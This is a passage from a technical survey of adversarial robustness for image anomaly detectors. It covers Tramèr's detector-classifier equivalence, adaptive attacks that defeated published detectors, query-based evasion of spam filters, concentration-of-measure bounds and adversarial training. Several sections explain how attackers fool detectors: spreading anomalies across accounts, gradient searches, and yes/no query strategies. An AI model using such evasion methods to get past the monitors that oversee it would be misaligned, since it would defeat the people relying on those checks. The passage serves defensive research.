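where Σ is the covariance matrix of the node probabilities under P, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and z depends on the chosen false-positive rate. Everything in the threshold except T and z comes from the trained circuit, so the designer doesn't have to keep any normal data for calibration. A batch a hundred times larger lowers the threshold tenfold, which lets the test detect smaller changes in the averages.

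Bhumika K and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't distinguish two distributions with the same expected values at all selected nodes. This limitation can make the test useless. Suppose P is two independent fair coin flips, and the circuit has one node for each coin and one for the pair. The nodes give ½, ½ and ¼ whatever the coins show. A source that always sends two heads therefore passes the test at every batch size, although its TV from P is 0.75 for a single input and approaches 1 as the batch grows. A circuit with different nodes could detect this source, but the designer would have to choose those nodes without knowing Q.

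An opponent can also weaken the evidence in a batch by mixing anomalies with normal inputs. If only 1% of inputs from the table's anomalous source are anomalies and the rest are draws from P, the TV per input drops from 0.1 to 0.001. Reaching a TVₙ of 0.69 then takes about a million inputs instead of 100. Opponents who control many accounts can send one anomaly from each, so the designer is back to testing single inputs unless something links the accounts. Pooling all traffic doesn't solve this, because it mixes the anomalies with everyone else's normal inputs. If the opponent needs only one accepted anomaly, it may get through long before the batch is large enough to expose its source.

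## How a robust detector yields a robust classifier

An opponent can often make a classifier err by slightly changing one normal input, without imitating the whole of P. From almost any photograph, a search can find an adversarial example, a version that looks the same to a person but gets a different label from the network. After attempts to build classifiers that label these inputs correctly went badly, researchers turned to detecting and rejecting them instead, as Carlini and Wagner (2017) describe in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that rejection, which had looked like the easier task, is easier only by a factor of two in the size of the change, provided that computing time does not matter.

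### Counting errors with and without rejection

The search starts from a normal input x with the correct label y and may move it by a distance of at most ε. For images, researchers mostly use two distances, both computed here with colour values rescaled from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1. The l∞ distance is the largest change to any single colour value, so a limit of 8/255 lets the search change every value by up to 8 of the original steps. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by about 13 steps gives an l2 distance of 2.9.

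The robust risk of a classifier f is the probability that a normal input has a wrongly labelled point nearby:

robust risk = Pr[ f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ within ε of x ].

A detector, in Tramèr's sense, is a classifier that may also reject an input instead of labelling it. Its errors are counted differently:

robust risk with detection = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y, or f(x′) is a wrong label for some x′ within ε of x ].

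Rejecting an unchanged input counts as an error, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything. A changed input counts as an error only if the detector accepts it with a wrong label, in which case it is called an accepted anomaly. The robust risk is the average error over starting points, assuming the worst possible change to each. Robust accuracy is 1 minus the robust risk, with or without detection.

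### From detector to classifier

Suppose the inputs are points on a line, and the only normal inputs are 0, in class A, and 10, in class B. A detector labels everything within 1 of 0 as A and everything within 1 of 10 as B, and it rejects the rest. A search that starts at 0 and moves by at most 8 cannot reach 9, the nearest point labelled B. A search from 10 fails in the same way, so detection is robust at distance 8.

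This detector yields a classifier that never rejects. When the detector rejects an input, the classifier looks for an accepted point within 4 of it and outputs that point's label. For example, the detector rejects 4, but the accepted points within 4 of it all lie between 0 and 1, so the classifier outputs A. For 6, they lie between 9 and 10, so it outputs B. The input 5 is within 4 of both 1 and 9, so it could get either label. Classification is still robust at distance 4, because a search that moves by at most 4 cannot reach 5 from 0 or from 10.

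Tramèr's first theorem generalizes this. If a detector has risk α on unchanged inputs and robust risk with detection β at distance ε, then some classifier has risk at most α and robust risk at most β at distance ε/2. Given an input z, the classifier runs the detector and keeps any label the detector returns. If the detector rejects z, the classifier looks for a point within ε/2 of z that the detector accepts, and copies that point's label. If there is no such point, the classifier guesses.

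To prove the theorem, take a normal input x and suppose that the classifier mislabels some z within ε/2 of it. This can happen in three ways:

- The detector accepted z with a wrong label. Since z is within ε of x, the detector is not robust at x.
- The detector rejected z, and the classifier copied a wrong label from an accepted point w within ε/2 of z. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to w is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so again the detector is not robust at x.
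- The detector rejected every point within ε/2 of z. One of those points is x itself, so the detector rejected an unchanged normal input.

In each case x counts towards the detector's robust risk. The classifier therefore fails only where the detector fails, so its robust risk is at most β. The classifier and detector give the same label on unchanged inputs that the detector accepts, so the classifier's ordinary risk is at most α. The argument applies to each input separately and holds for any P.

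Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender repeats each bit five times, so the only valid messages are 00000 and 11111. The receiver can detect any error that flips up to four bits. To correct an error, the receiver picks the nearest valid message, so 01001 becomes 00000. This works if at most two bits flipped. After three flips, the receiver still detects the error but corrects it to the wrong message. Normal inputs correspond to valid messages, and the search corresponds to noise. Unlike an engineer, who can choose valid messages that lie far apart, the designer of an image classifier cannot change the distances between photographs.

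The theorem also implies that limits on classifiers apply to detectors. Suppose every classifier for a task with low ordinary risk has a robust risk of at least β at distance ε. Then every detector with the same low ordinary risk has a robust risk with detection of at least β at distance 2ε, because a better detector would yield a classifier that violates the first bound. (Tramèr's paper gives ε/2 here, but 2ε follows from the theorem.) Known trade-offs between ordinary and robust accuracy therefore apply to detectors, as do lower bounds on the number of training examples.

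Limits that depend on computing power do not carry over, because the new classifier may be far too slow to run. At an l∞ distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to nine levels, which gives up to about 10^2931 images to search. The classifier needs to find only one image that the detector accepts, because a robust detector labels every accepted image within ε of x correctly, but no known shortcut is guaranteed to find one. The construction needs no extra training data, because it uses the finished detector unchanged.

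### From classifier to detector

The second theorem constructs a detector from a robust classifier. If a classifier has robust risk β at distance ε/2, then there is a detector whose risk and robust risk with detection at distance ε are both at most β. The detector runs the classifier on its input z and on every point within ε/2 of z. If any of those points gets a different label from z, the detector rejects z. Otherwise it accepts z and outputs the shared label.

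Let x be a normal input at which the classifier is robust. The classifier gives the correct label y to every point within ε/2 of x, so the detector accepts x with that label. Now suppose the detector accepts some z within ε of x with a wrong label. Then the classifier gives that wrong label to every point within ε/2 of z. The point halfway between x and z is within ε/2 of both, so it would need both labels, which is a contradiction. The detector is therefore robust wherever the classifier is.

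On the line, a classifier that labels points below 5 as A and points from 5 upwards as B is robust at distance 4. The detector built from it rejects every point from 1 up to 9 and is robust at distance 8.

Tramèr states both theorems for an arbitrary metric, but this proof needs a point halfway between two inputs, and under some metrics there may not be one. For example, if a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can correct one flipped bit, and therefore any error of up to 1.5 bits, since only whole bits can flip. The theorem would then imply that the receiver can detect three flipped bits, which is impossible because three flips turn 000 into 111, another valid codeword. Halfway points do exist under the l∞ and l2 distances if colour values can vary continuously.

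The detector's longer range also leads to false positives. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveys the classifiers on RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every classifier with the same set of attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on it labels 93.6% of unchanged photographs correctly, and 75.28% remain correct under attacks at an l∞ distance of 8/255. The detector built from it would have about the same robust accuracy at 16/255. But at least 18% of unchanged photographs are labelled correctly and lie within 8/255 of a point with a different label, and the detector would reject all of these.

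### What 14 published detectors implied

By Tramèr's theorems, claiming a classifier with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 is equivalent, apart from computing time, to claiming a detector with 90% at 8/255. In 2022 a specialist would have doubted the first claim, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. The second would have been harder to judge, because there was no established record for detectors to compare it with.

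A detector that implies a record-breaking but slow classifier is less suspicious if extra computing time makes robustness easier to achieve. Tramèr does not claim to know whether it does, but gives reasons to doubt it. Classifiers trained on adversarial examples can reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images and still do much worse on new ones, which suggests that they lack data, not computation. The classifier in the theorem is also more restricted than one with unlimited training time, because it uses its extra computation only when it labels an input.

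Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he added up the false-positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the ordinary classification error, and took the sum as the robust risk. One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, for example, so its robust accuracy was at least 56%. The sum may count some images twice, so the claims may really be stronger than his figures. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

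| Distance ε in the detector's claim | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at ε/2, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| l2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| l2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| l2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| l2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| l∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| l∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| l∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| l∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |

The detector with 75% robust accuracy at an l2 distance of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Across all datasets, 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best known. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far better, which fits most of them, but one detector for ImageNet photographs implied 7% where the best classifier had 5%. The most extreme claim, for the handwritten digits of MNIST, allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit,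 so a search could often replace one digit with another.

Most of the 14 papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr interprets those results as estimates of the worst case. The theorem would not contradict an author who claimed only to catch the attacks tested, but readers could infer little from that claim about how the detector would perform against a directed search.

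Classifiers have improved since 2022, but they still fall short of the accuracies that the l∞ claims imply. The claims of 81% and 80% imply classifiers with those accuracies at 10/255 and 13/255. The best figure in Bunzel's survey is 75.28% at the smaller distance of 8/255, and accuracy cannot rise as the distance grows. The claim of 96% at 4/255 is also higher than any classifier has reached in the same l∞ ranking, where no model correctly labels more than 95.23% of even unchanged photographs. This comparison favours the classifiers, since the ranking includes models trained on extra data. For l2, Bunzel covers only a distance of 0.5, so we cannot tell from his figures how much the gap at 1.45 has narrowed.

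Certified defences come with a proof that no change within the stated distance can cause an error, so their figures cannot be inflated by weak attacks. In 2022 the best certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances the figures were 33% and 32%. This is close to what the theorems predict, and the detector was fast enough to use. Tramèr concedes that the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because unlimited computing time plainly does help with certification: one could check every point within the distance. (Certificates for novelty detectors, which have to cover inputs from other sources, are a separate subject.)

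### What adaptive evaluations found

In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker designs the search after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends this kind of evaluation for every proposed defence. Detectors have performed poorly in such tests.

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector caught 98.5% of adversarial MNIST digits from a search that wasn't designed to evade it, but a search that was designed to do so always succeeded, with changes only about 10% larger than an undefended network required. Another detector rejected inputs whose network features had a low estimated density. On CIFAR-10 it failed even against a search that wasn't designed to evade it, because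 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the photographs they came from. The most resistant detector measured how much the network's outputs varied when parts of it were switched off at random. Evading it on CIFAR-10 took changes about five times as large as an undefended network required, but they were still invisible to people.

Three years later, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation by their own designers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, several of them detectors, and got past all of them. One detector with a claimed detection rate of 71.4% caught none of the attacks. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the robust accuracy of two versions of another detector fell from 30% to 11% and from 55% to 37%. The 37% held up under further checks, so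 the detector had real robustness, though less than an ordinary classifier trained on adversarial examples.

Six of the 14 detectors in Tramèr's later survey had already failed in one of these two evaluations. Five of the six implied a classifier better than the best known, so the check would have given an early warning. The sixth, whose detection rate fell from 71.4% to zero, appears in the table with 66% at 8/255, well below the 79% of the best classifier. Tramèr's check can miss a false claim like this one because the claimed performance is modest.

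Recent results are similar. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) had a robust accuracy of only 21–23%, at a false-positive rate of 5%, when its designers attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) attacked four standard kinds of detector on three image datasets, with l∞ changes of up to 8/255. The detectors accepted 97–100% of the successful adversarial examples. One of them scored each image by the network's confidence in its label, which Hendrycks and Gimpel had proposed as a baseline for OOD detection. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.027, which means it nearly always scored the changed images as more normal than the unchanged ones.

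Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector, a second network trained against such searches, accepted 51–57% of the adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy with detection is therefore at most slightly above 40%. This result is believable by Tramèr's standard, since it implies a classifier with the same accuracy at 4/255, which is about half the accuracy of the best classifier in 2022. The detector had trained only on l∞ changes. When the search used l2 changes instead, the detector accepted about 96% of the adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, but only 38% on one of the other datasets.

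### When rejecting a changed input has a cost

Tramèr's definition does not penalize a detector for rejecting a changed input, however small the change. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object that this rewards useless detectors. A self-driving car that rejects a speed-limit sign because of a speck of dirt may need a human to take over. They examined an MNIST detector that rejected 1.82% of unchanged digits and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% at an l∞ distance of 0.4. For 99.3% of the test digits, it also rejected at least one version changed by no more than 0.02.

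They propose to count rejection as an error when the change is at most αε, for some α between 0 and 1, and to allow it for larger changes. They prove that a classifier can then be turned into a detector with the same guarantee if it is robust at the larger of (α + δ)ε and (1 − δ)ε, where the designer may choose δ. The best choice makes the two equal, and the classifier then has to be robust at

(1 + α)ε/2.

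At α = 0 this is Tramèr's ε/2. At α = 1 it is ε, and rejection no longer helps. On the line, suppose ε is 8 and the detector has to label every input within 2 of a normal one correctly, so α is ¼. It must then label 8 as B, but a search can reach 8 from 0, so no such detector exists. The formula gives the same result, since the detector would yield a classifier that is robust at distance 5, which is impossible because the point 5 is equally far from 0 and 10.

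### Where the theorems do not apply

Tramèr's theorems apply to detectors fixed before the search begins. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, study a learner that sees the whole batch of test inputs, possibly already changed by an attacker, before it decides how to label them. They apply Tramèr's construction to this setting and show that rejection helps more there. If the classes are far enough apart for such a learner to withstand changes of size ε without rejection, it can withstand changes of up to 3ε with rejection. This guarantee holds only if the learner finds a suitable classifier, which it may fail to do even when one exists. A practical version reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier they knew of.

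The proofs also need a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. An adversarial patch is a sticker that changes one block of pixels as much as the attacker likes, and its size is not such a distance. Adding two small patches in opposite corners of a photograph takes two small steps, but no single small patch produces the combined change. The theorems therefore set no limit on patch detectors, which have a mixed record in adaptive evaluations. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that one of two methods for locating patches remained robust and the other was easy to bypass. An attack designed to evade the detector in *SpaNN* (2025) also reduced the performance of two older detectors far below their published results.

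Tramèr's theorems limit novelty detection only where the system also has to tell several kinds of normal input apart, so they do not limit a detector that only accepts or rejects. If all normal inputs belong to one class, such as photographs of whole tablets, no accepted input can have a wrong label. The robust risk with detection is then the false-positive rate, and the classifier built from the detector always gives the same answer.

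Even then, they cover only inputs within ε of normal data. The detector built from the classifier on the line makes no errors at distance 8, which is the best possible score. It also accepts the input 1,000,000 and labels it B, because the classifier gives every point within 4 of it the same label. The original detector, which accepted only points within 1 of 0 or 10, would have rejected that input, yet both detectors have zero robust risk with detection.

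## How far a search must go to find an accepted anomaly

A detector that misses very few anomalies still leaves some for a searcher to find. Two measures of the difficulty of finding one are the number of attempts it takes and how far the searcher has to change an input before the detector accepts it.

### Blind sampling

Suppose a searcher learns nothing from failed attempts and simply draws inputs at random from some proposal distribution over the target set. If the detector accepts a share q of these draws, the chance that at least one of N independent tries succeeds is

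1 − (1 − q)^N.

If each independent try has probability q = 0.001 of finding an accepted anomaly, a search of a thousand tries finds at least one 63% of the time, and a search of three thousand does so 95% of the time. If q is one in a billion, a search of a million tries finds none 99.9% of the time.

Like the detector's power, q depends on the distribution that the inputs come from. If 10 million random draws produce no accepted anomaly, a tester can be 95% confident that q is below about 3 in 10 million, but only for the distribution sampled.

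### Searches that use feedback

The formula fails for a search that uses the result of one query to choose the next. Suppose a message has 20 on-or-off features, and a filter accepts exactly one of the 1,048,576 combinations. Random guessing takes about a million queries on average. If the filter also reports how many settings are wrong, the searcher can flip each feature in turn, keep the flips that lower that number, and find the accepted combination in at most 21 queries.

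A searcher can get similar help from a neural network's gradient, which lists how much the score would change for a small change in each input value. With a copy of the network, the searcher can compute all of these numbers at once. A searcher who sees only scores can estimate them for a CIFAR-10 photograph by slightly changing each of its 3,072 colour values in turn, which takes 3,073 queries per step.

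Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but a gradient search that moved only along the inner sphere found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from its starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

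These errors lie in the support of P, so even a novelty score built with perfect knowledge of P gives no basis for flagging them. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, on this dataset, there is no hope of finding a characteristic that identifies an adversarial example as the result of tampering.

### Searches that get only yes or no

Many systems reveal only whether they accept an input. A spammer can open an account with a mail provider, send test messages to it and see which ones arrive. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) calculated how many queries a search needs when either the accepted or the rejected region is convex. The searcher starts with an ideal message, which the detector rejects, and one other message that it accepts. The searcher then looks for an accepted message whose distance from the ideal one is at most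 1 + ε times the smallest distance possible for an accepted message.

The search narrows the gap between a lower and an upper bound on the smallest distance. If the upper bound is initially 1,000 times the lower one and the searcher wants to come within 1% of the smallest distance, the search takes L = 10 rounds of binary search. The number of queries per round depends on the shape of the regions and on how the searcher measures distance.

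Suppose the rejected region is convex, and distance is the l1 distance, the sum of the sizes of the changes to all D features. The messages within a given distance of the searcher's ideal message form a diamond with 2D corners, and at each corner only one feature has changed. Each round of the search tests the corners at one distance. If the detector rejects every corner, convexity implies that it rejects the whole diamond, so the searcher has to look farther out. If it accepts a corner, the searcher has a closer candidate. With 1,000 features, a round takes at most 2,000 queries, and a search of ten rounds takes at most 20,000. A refined version needs on the order of L + √L·D queries, where L is the number of rounds, and no method can guarantee success with fewer than D.

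The same problem is much harder under the l2 distance. With 1,000 features, coming within a factor of two of the smallest distance can take more than 10^62 queries. This gives the detector only limited protection, because some searchers will settle for a factor of about √D, or 32, which they can reach by checking the corners.

Many novelty detectors accept a convex region of inputs, such as a ball around the normal data, or all inputs above a density threshold when the logarithm of the density is concave, as it is for a bell curve. To search such a region, the searcher samples points from it by random walk, computes their centre, cuts the region through that centre, and discards the side that cannot contain an input closer to the target anomaly. With high probability, each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume. For D features, the search takes on the order of D^5 queries under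 either l1 or l2 distance, ignoring logarithmic factors. This growth is polynomial, but it means roughly 3 million queries for 20 features and 10^15 for 1,000, which is hardly practical. A searcher with a copy of the detector needs no queries, because finding the nearest point in a known convex region is a standard optimization problem.

In all of these cases, the searcher can avoid working out the detector's whole boundary, which can take exponentially many queries for a general convex region. But Nelson and colleagues assume a fixed, deterministic detector and a searcher who can query any combination of features, whereas a real spammer has to write a message with those features. Distance is also only a proxy for usefulness, since the nearest accepted message may have lost its link to the shop and so no longer be in the target set.

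The accepted region of a neural network is usually not convex, so these bounds don't apply to it. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) instead gives a lower bound on queries that depends on how unpredictable a model's errors are to someone who knows neither its training sample nor the randomness used in training. If a designer could retrain a detector so that its errors moved unpredictably, a searcher with few queries would struggle to find them, unless the searcher had a leaked copy of the retrained detector.

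### The distance to the missed region

In high dimensions, even rare errors can be close to almost every point. This results from concentration of measure, the tendency for nearly all of a high-dimensional distribution's probability to lie close to any region that holds a modest share of it.

Take an input x₀ and add independent normal noise with standard deviation s to each of its coordinates. Let m be the probability that a noisy version falls in the missed region, which here is the set of anomalies that the detector accepts. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use a classical result called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If m is below one half, at least half of the noisy versions lie within

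−s · Φ⁻¹(m)

of the missed region, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. More generally, the share that lies within a distance r is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + r/s). This gives the following distances:

| Probability m of the missed region | At least half lie within | At least 99% lie within |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33s | 4.65s |
| 0.1% | 3.09s | 5.42s |
| One in a million | 4.75s | 7.08s |
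| One in a billion | 6.00s | 8.32s |

Ordinary samples are farther apart in higher dimensions, although the number of dimensions does not appear in the formula. Two noisy versions of a CIFAR-10 photograph differ by about 1.4s in each of 3,072 colour values, for an l2 distance of about 78s. A missed region with a probability of one in a million is at most about a sixteenth of that distance from a typical noisy image. In three dimensions, two samples are only about 2.4s apart, so the same bound would be about twice the distance between them.

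The missed region that is hardest for a searcher to reach is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If its probability is 1%, the boundary is 2.33s from the centre of the noise, and a typical noisy sample can reach it by moving that far in a single direction. A missed region of any other shape with the same probability is at least as close to the median sample. The gradient gives the searcher the right direction, whereas a 2.33s step in a random direction rarely reaches the region because, in 3,072 dimensions, it typically moves only about 0.04s towards the boundary.

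Moving errors much farther away requires making them far rarer. Doubling the bound from 2.33s to 4.65s, for example, requires cutting the error rate m from 1% to less than two in a million. At m = 1% and noise of s = 0.1, the median noisy image is within 0.23 of an error. A search could cover that distance by changing every colour value by about one step out of 255.

### Random samples and the clean centre

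The inequality applies to noisy samples, and the clean input x₀ may be much farther from any error. Suppose the missed region consists of all points more than 57.1s from x₀. In 3,072 dimensions, about 1% of noisy samples fall in it. A typical noisy sample is 55.4s from x₀, so it needs to move only about 1.7s outwards to reach the region, while x₀ would need to move 57.1s. The formula −s · Φ⁻¹(m) gives the distance from x₀ to the missed region only if that region is a half-space.

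Ford and colleagues found that image classifiers often behave as if their errors filled a half-space. They measured the noise level at which various CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks mislabelled 1% of noisy images, then used a gradient search to find errors near the clean images. Most distances were close to the half-space prediction. For one photograph of a panda, adding noise with standard deviation s = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The half-space formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246 from the clean photograph, and the search found one at 0.189, while typical noisy versions were 31.4 away. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

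A designer can therefore use random noise to check claims of robustness, which takes little compute. Several published defences made gradient searches fail without removing the errors, and these defences also failed to improve performance in noise. But the check can wrongly count against a network that resists small changes better. An MNIST network trained on adversarial examples resisted such changes better than an ordinary network, yet it labelled only 78.2% of digits correctly in strong noise, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary one.

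### Limits for whole distributions

Gilmer and colleagues proved a similar bound for data spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. If a model misclassifies a share m of the sphere, the mean distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most on the order of Φ⁻¹(1 − m)/√n. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts this limit at about 0.10, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. They trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data, and the measured distances were all close to the limit.

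The bound does not apply to a model without errors, and such a model can exist. One simple network learned to separate the spheres perfectly when it had unlimited training data. When it was trained on a million examples, it made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but searches could still find errors. Of the 500 coefficients that defined its boundary, 325 were wrong.

Images with colour values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube instead. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider a class of images whose probability density never exceeds U, where 1 is the density of a uniform distribution over the cube. If a classifier assigns at most half of the cube to this class, then the share of its images that are either misclassified or within an l2 distance ε of a different label is at least

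1 − U · e^(−2πε²)/(2πε).

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. The cube of CIFAR-10-sized images has a diagonal of 55.4, so a distance of 1 is short. But U is a maximum density and can be enormous. Images whose colour values are all below one half fill about 10^−925 of the cube, so a class confined to them has a U of at least about 10^925. The bound is then useful only once ε reaches about 18, which is not much less than the typical distance of 22.6 between two random points in the cube.

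A novelty detector normally accepts far less than half of the cube, so the theorem applies to the normal class. It implies that most normal inputs are near a rejected input, which doesn't help a search for accepted anomalies. Showing that anomalies are near accepted inputs requires starting from the volume of the accepted region. By a lemma of Shafahi and colleagues, if a detector accepts a millionth of the cube, at least half of the cube lies within 1.9 of the accepted region. If the detector accepts only images with every value below one half, the lemma guarantees only a distance of about 26, which is longer than the typical distance between random images. A random image is actually about 11 away from that region, so a search would have to change it drastically.

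Shafahi and colleagues argue that vulnerability comes mainly from the data distribution, not the number of dimensions. For instance, repeating every pixel of a photograph in a two-by-two block quadruples the number of dimensions but doubles every l2 distance, so a misclassified image that was a tenth as far away as another photograph stays a tenth as far away.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends the argument to any distribution and any distance. Let h(α, ε) be the lowest probability that an input falls within ε of a set, taken over all sets with probability at least α. If a model's error rate is α, its errors form one such set. A search of range ε succeeds from every input within ε of an error, so its success rate is at least h(α, ε). If the distribution is concentrated, h is close to 1 even for small α and ε. These results concern whether nearby errors exist,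 and finding them could still be computationally infeasible. However, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives polynomial-time searches for some concentrated distributions.

### Measured concentration in images

Whether these limits explain the weakness of real image models depends on how concentrated real images are. Gilmer and colleagues found early evidence that MNIST is not concentrated enough. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the mean distance from a digit to the nearest error was 1.3. They then built a half-space that contained 1% of the digits, yet the mean distance from a digit to it was 6.59. The digits vary much more in some directions than in others, and this half-space cuts off the end of the direction in which they vary most. Another half-space, along a direction in which they vary little, contained only 0.01% of the digits, but the mean distance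 to it was 0.084. So a model's vulnerability depends heavily on where its errors fall, which was not true on the sphere.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a general method. It uses a sample of images to search for a region that contains at least a share α of the data and has as little data as possible within ε of it. For the l∞ distance, the candidates are regions outside a union of boxes. The estimate converges to the true value of h as the number of boxes and the sample size grow together at suitable rates. On image benchmarks including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the theoretical minimum was far below the vulnerability of the best models trained to resist attacks in most settings, so concentration of measure is not the only reason these models fail.

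This result does not rule out robust classifiers, and by Tramèr's second theorem such a classifier would yield a detector that is robust at twice the distance. But Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that they showed only that a favourable error region exists. Training a model whose errors fall there may be much harder, or infeasible.

Their estimate may also be too optimistic, because it treats any region with enough probability as a possible set of errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors of leading classifiers tend to fall on images whose correct label is itself uncertain. Limiting the estimate to such regions can only raise the minimum vulnerability, because there are fewer regions to choose from. This limit therefore explains part of the gap, though not necessarily all of it.

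According to *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023), a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class packs most of its probability into a small part of the input space. Although this property is also called concentration, such data violate the impossibility results' assumption of a bounded, spread-out density. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) adds that the classes must also be far enough apart, and that checking this is generally intractable for natural images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, concludes that the sphere bound alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples. These geometric results therefore don't settle whether a robust detector exists for photographs.

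## Training detectors against a search

Designers have tried to build robust detectors for photographs without a proof that such detectors can exist. They usually use adversarial training, which runs a search during training and teaches the network the right answers for the inputs that the search finds. A search for accepted anomalies has to start from anomalies, and designers rarely have any from Q, so they use auxiliary outliers. These are images that stand in for Q, such as random noise or a large collection of unrelated photographs.

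### The inner search

Each round of training has three steps. The designer draws a batch of normal images and a batch of auxiliary outliers. An inner search then moves each outlier by up to a distance ε, looking for a version that the network treats as normal. Finally, the designer adjusts the network's parameters θ so that it labels the normal images correctly and rejects the altered outliers. The next round repeats the search against the adjusted network. Together, the rounds approximately solve a min-max problem:

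minimize over θ: average of L_in(x) over normal x + λ · average over outliers z of [ max of L_out(u) over all u within ε of z ].

Here L_in measures errors on normal images, L_out(u) is large when the network accepts u, and λ sets how much the outliers count. Some methods also put a maximum inside the first average, so that the search alters normal images as well.

The inner search usually follows the gradient. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) sets ε to an l∞ distance of 8/255 and starts the search from a random point within that distance of the outlier. At each of five steps, the search moves every colour value by 2/255 in the direction that raises L_out, then brings any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit.

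A search of this kind can miss the true maximum, so an AUC measured under search is only an upper limit on the worst-case AUC. Only a certificate can give a lower limit. In Chen and colleagues' standard test, which used a 40-step search, their CIFAR-10 detector had an AUC of 0.889. The AUC fell to 0.838 under a stronger search with 100 steps and five random starting points.

### Noise as the outlier

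*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proposed adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET). Its detector is an ordinary classifier that treats an input as novel if no class gets a high probability. The auxiliary outliers are noise images, half made by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing pixels at random, all slightly blurred. The inner search alters only these noise images, looking for versions that the classifier labels with high confidence. It may change each colour value by up to 0.3, nearly ten times 8/255.

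With CIFAR-10 as normal data, the network trained against a search had an AUC of 0.999 on noise altered by the search, compared with 0.035 for an ordinary classifier. A third network, trained on the same kind of noise without a search, detected unaltered noise perfectly, but its AUC fell to 0.032 on altered noise. In this experiment, training on examples of outliers gave no protection against altered noise unless the training also included the search.

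Training on noise helped the network less with detecting other photographs. ACET raised the AUC for unaltered house numbers from 0.850 to 0.981, but for CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 other classes of object, the AUC stayed at about 0.85.

Hein and colleagues also proved a limit on what such training can achieve. Most image classifiers consist of piecewise linear units, so they divide the input space into finitely many regions and are linear within each. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the outputs for different classes grow in proportion to the multiplier. If the outputs for two classes are 2t and t, where t is the multiplier, the first class gets a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which is 99.995% at t = 10. The theorem shows that, under a mild condition, confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction. A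 detector that accepts any confidently labelled input therefore accepts some anomalies in almost every direction, however its designer trained it.

The theorem does not directly apply to images, because colour values have an upper limit, but it describes a real tendency. Random images had to be multiplied by a median factor of 8.1 before an ordinary CIFAR-10 network labelled them with 99.9% confidence. After ACET training the factor was 45.3, so the training had moved the accepted anomalies farther out but had not removed them. A designer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by adding a class for outliers, because that may be the class whose probability approaches 100%.

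### Choosing harder outliers

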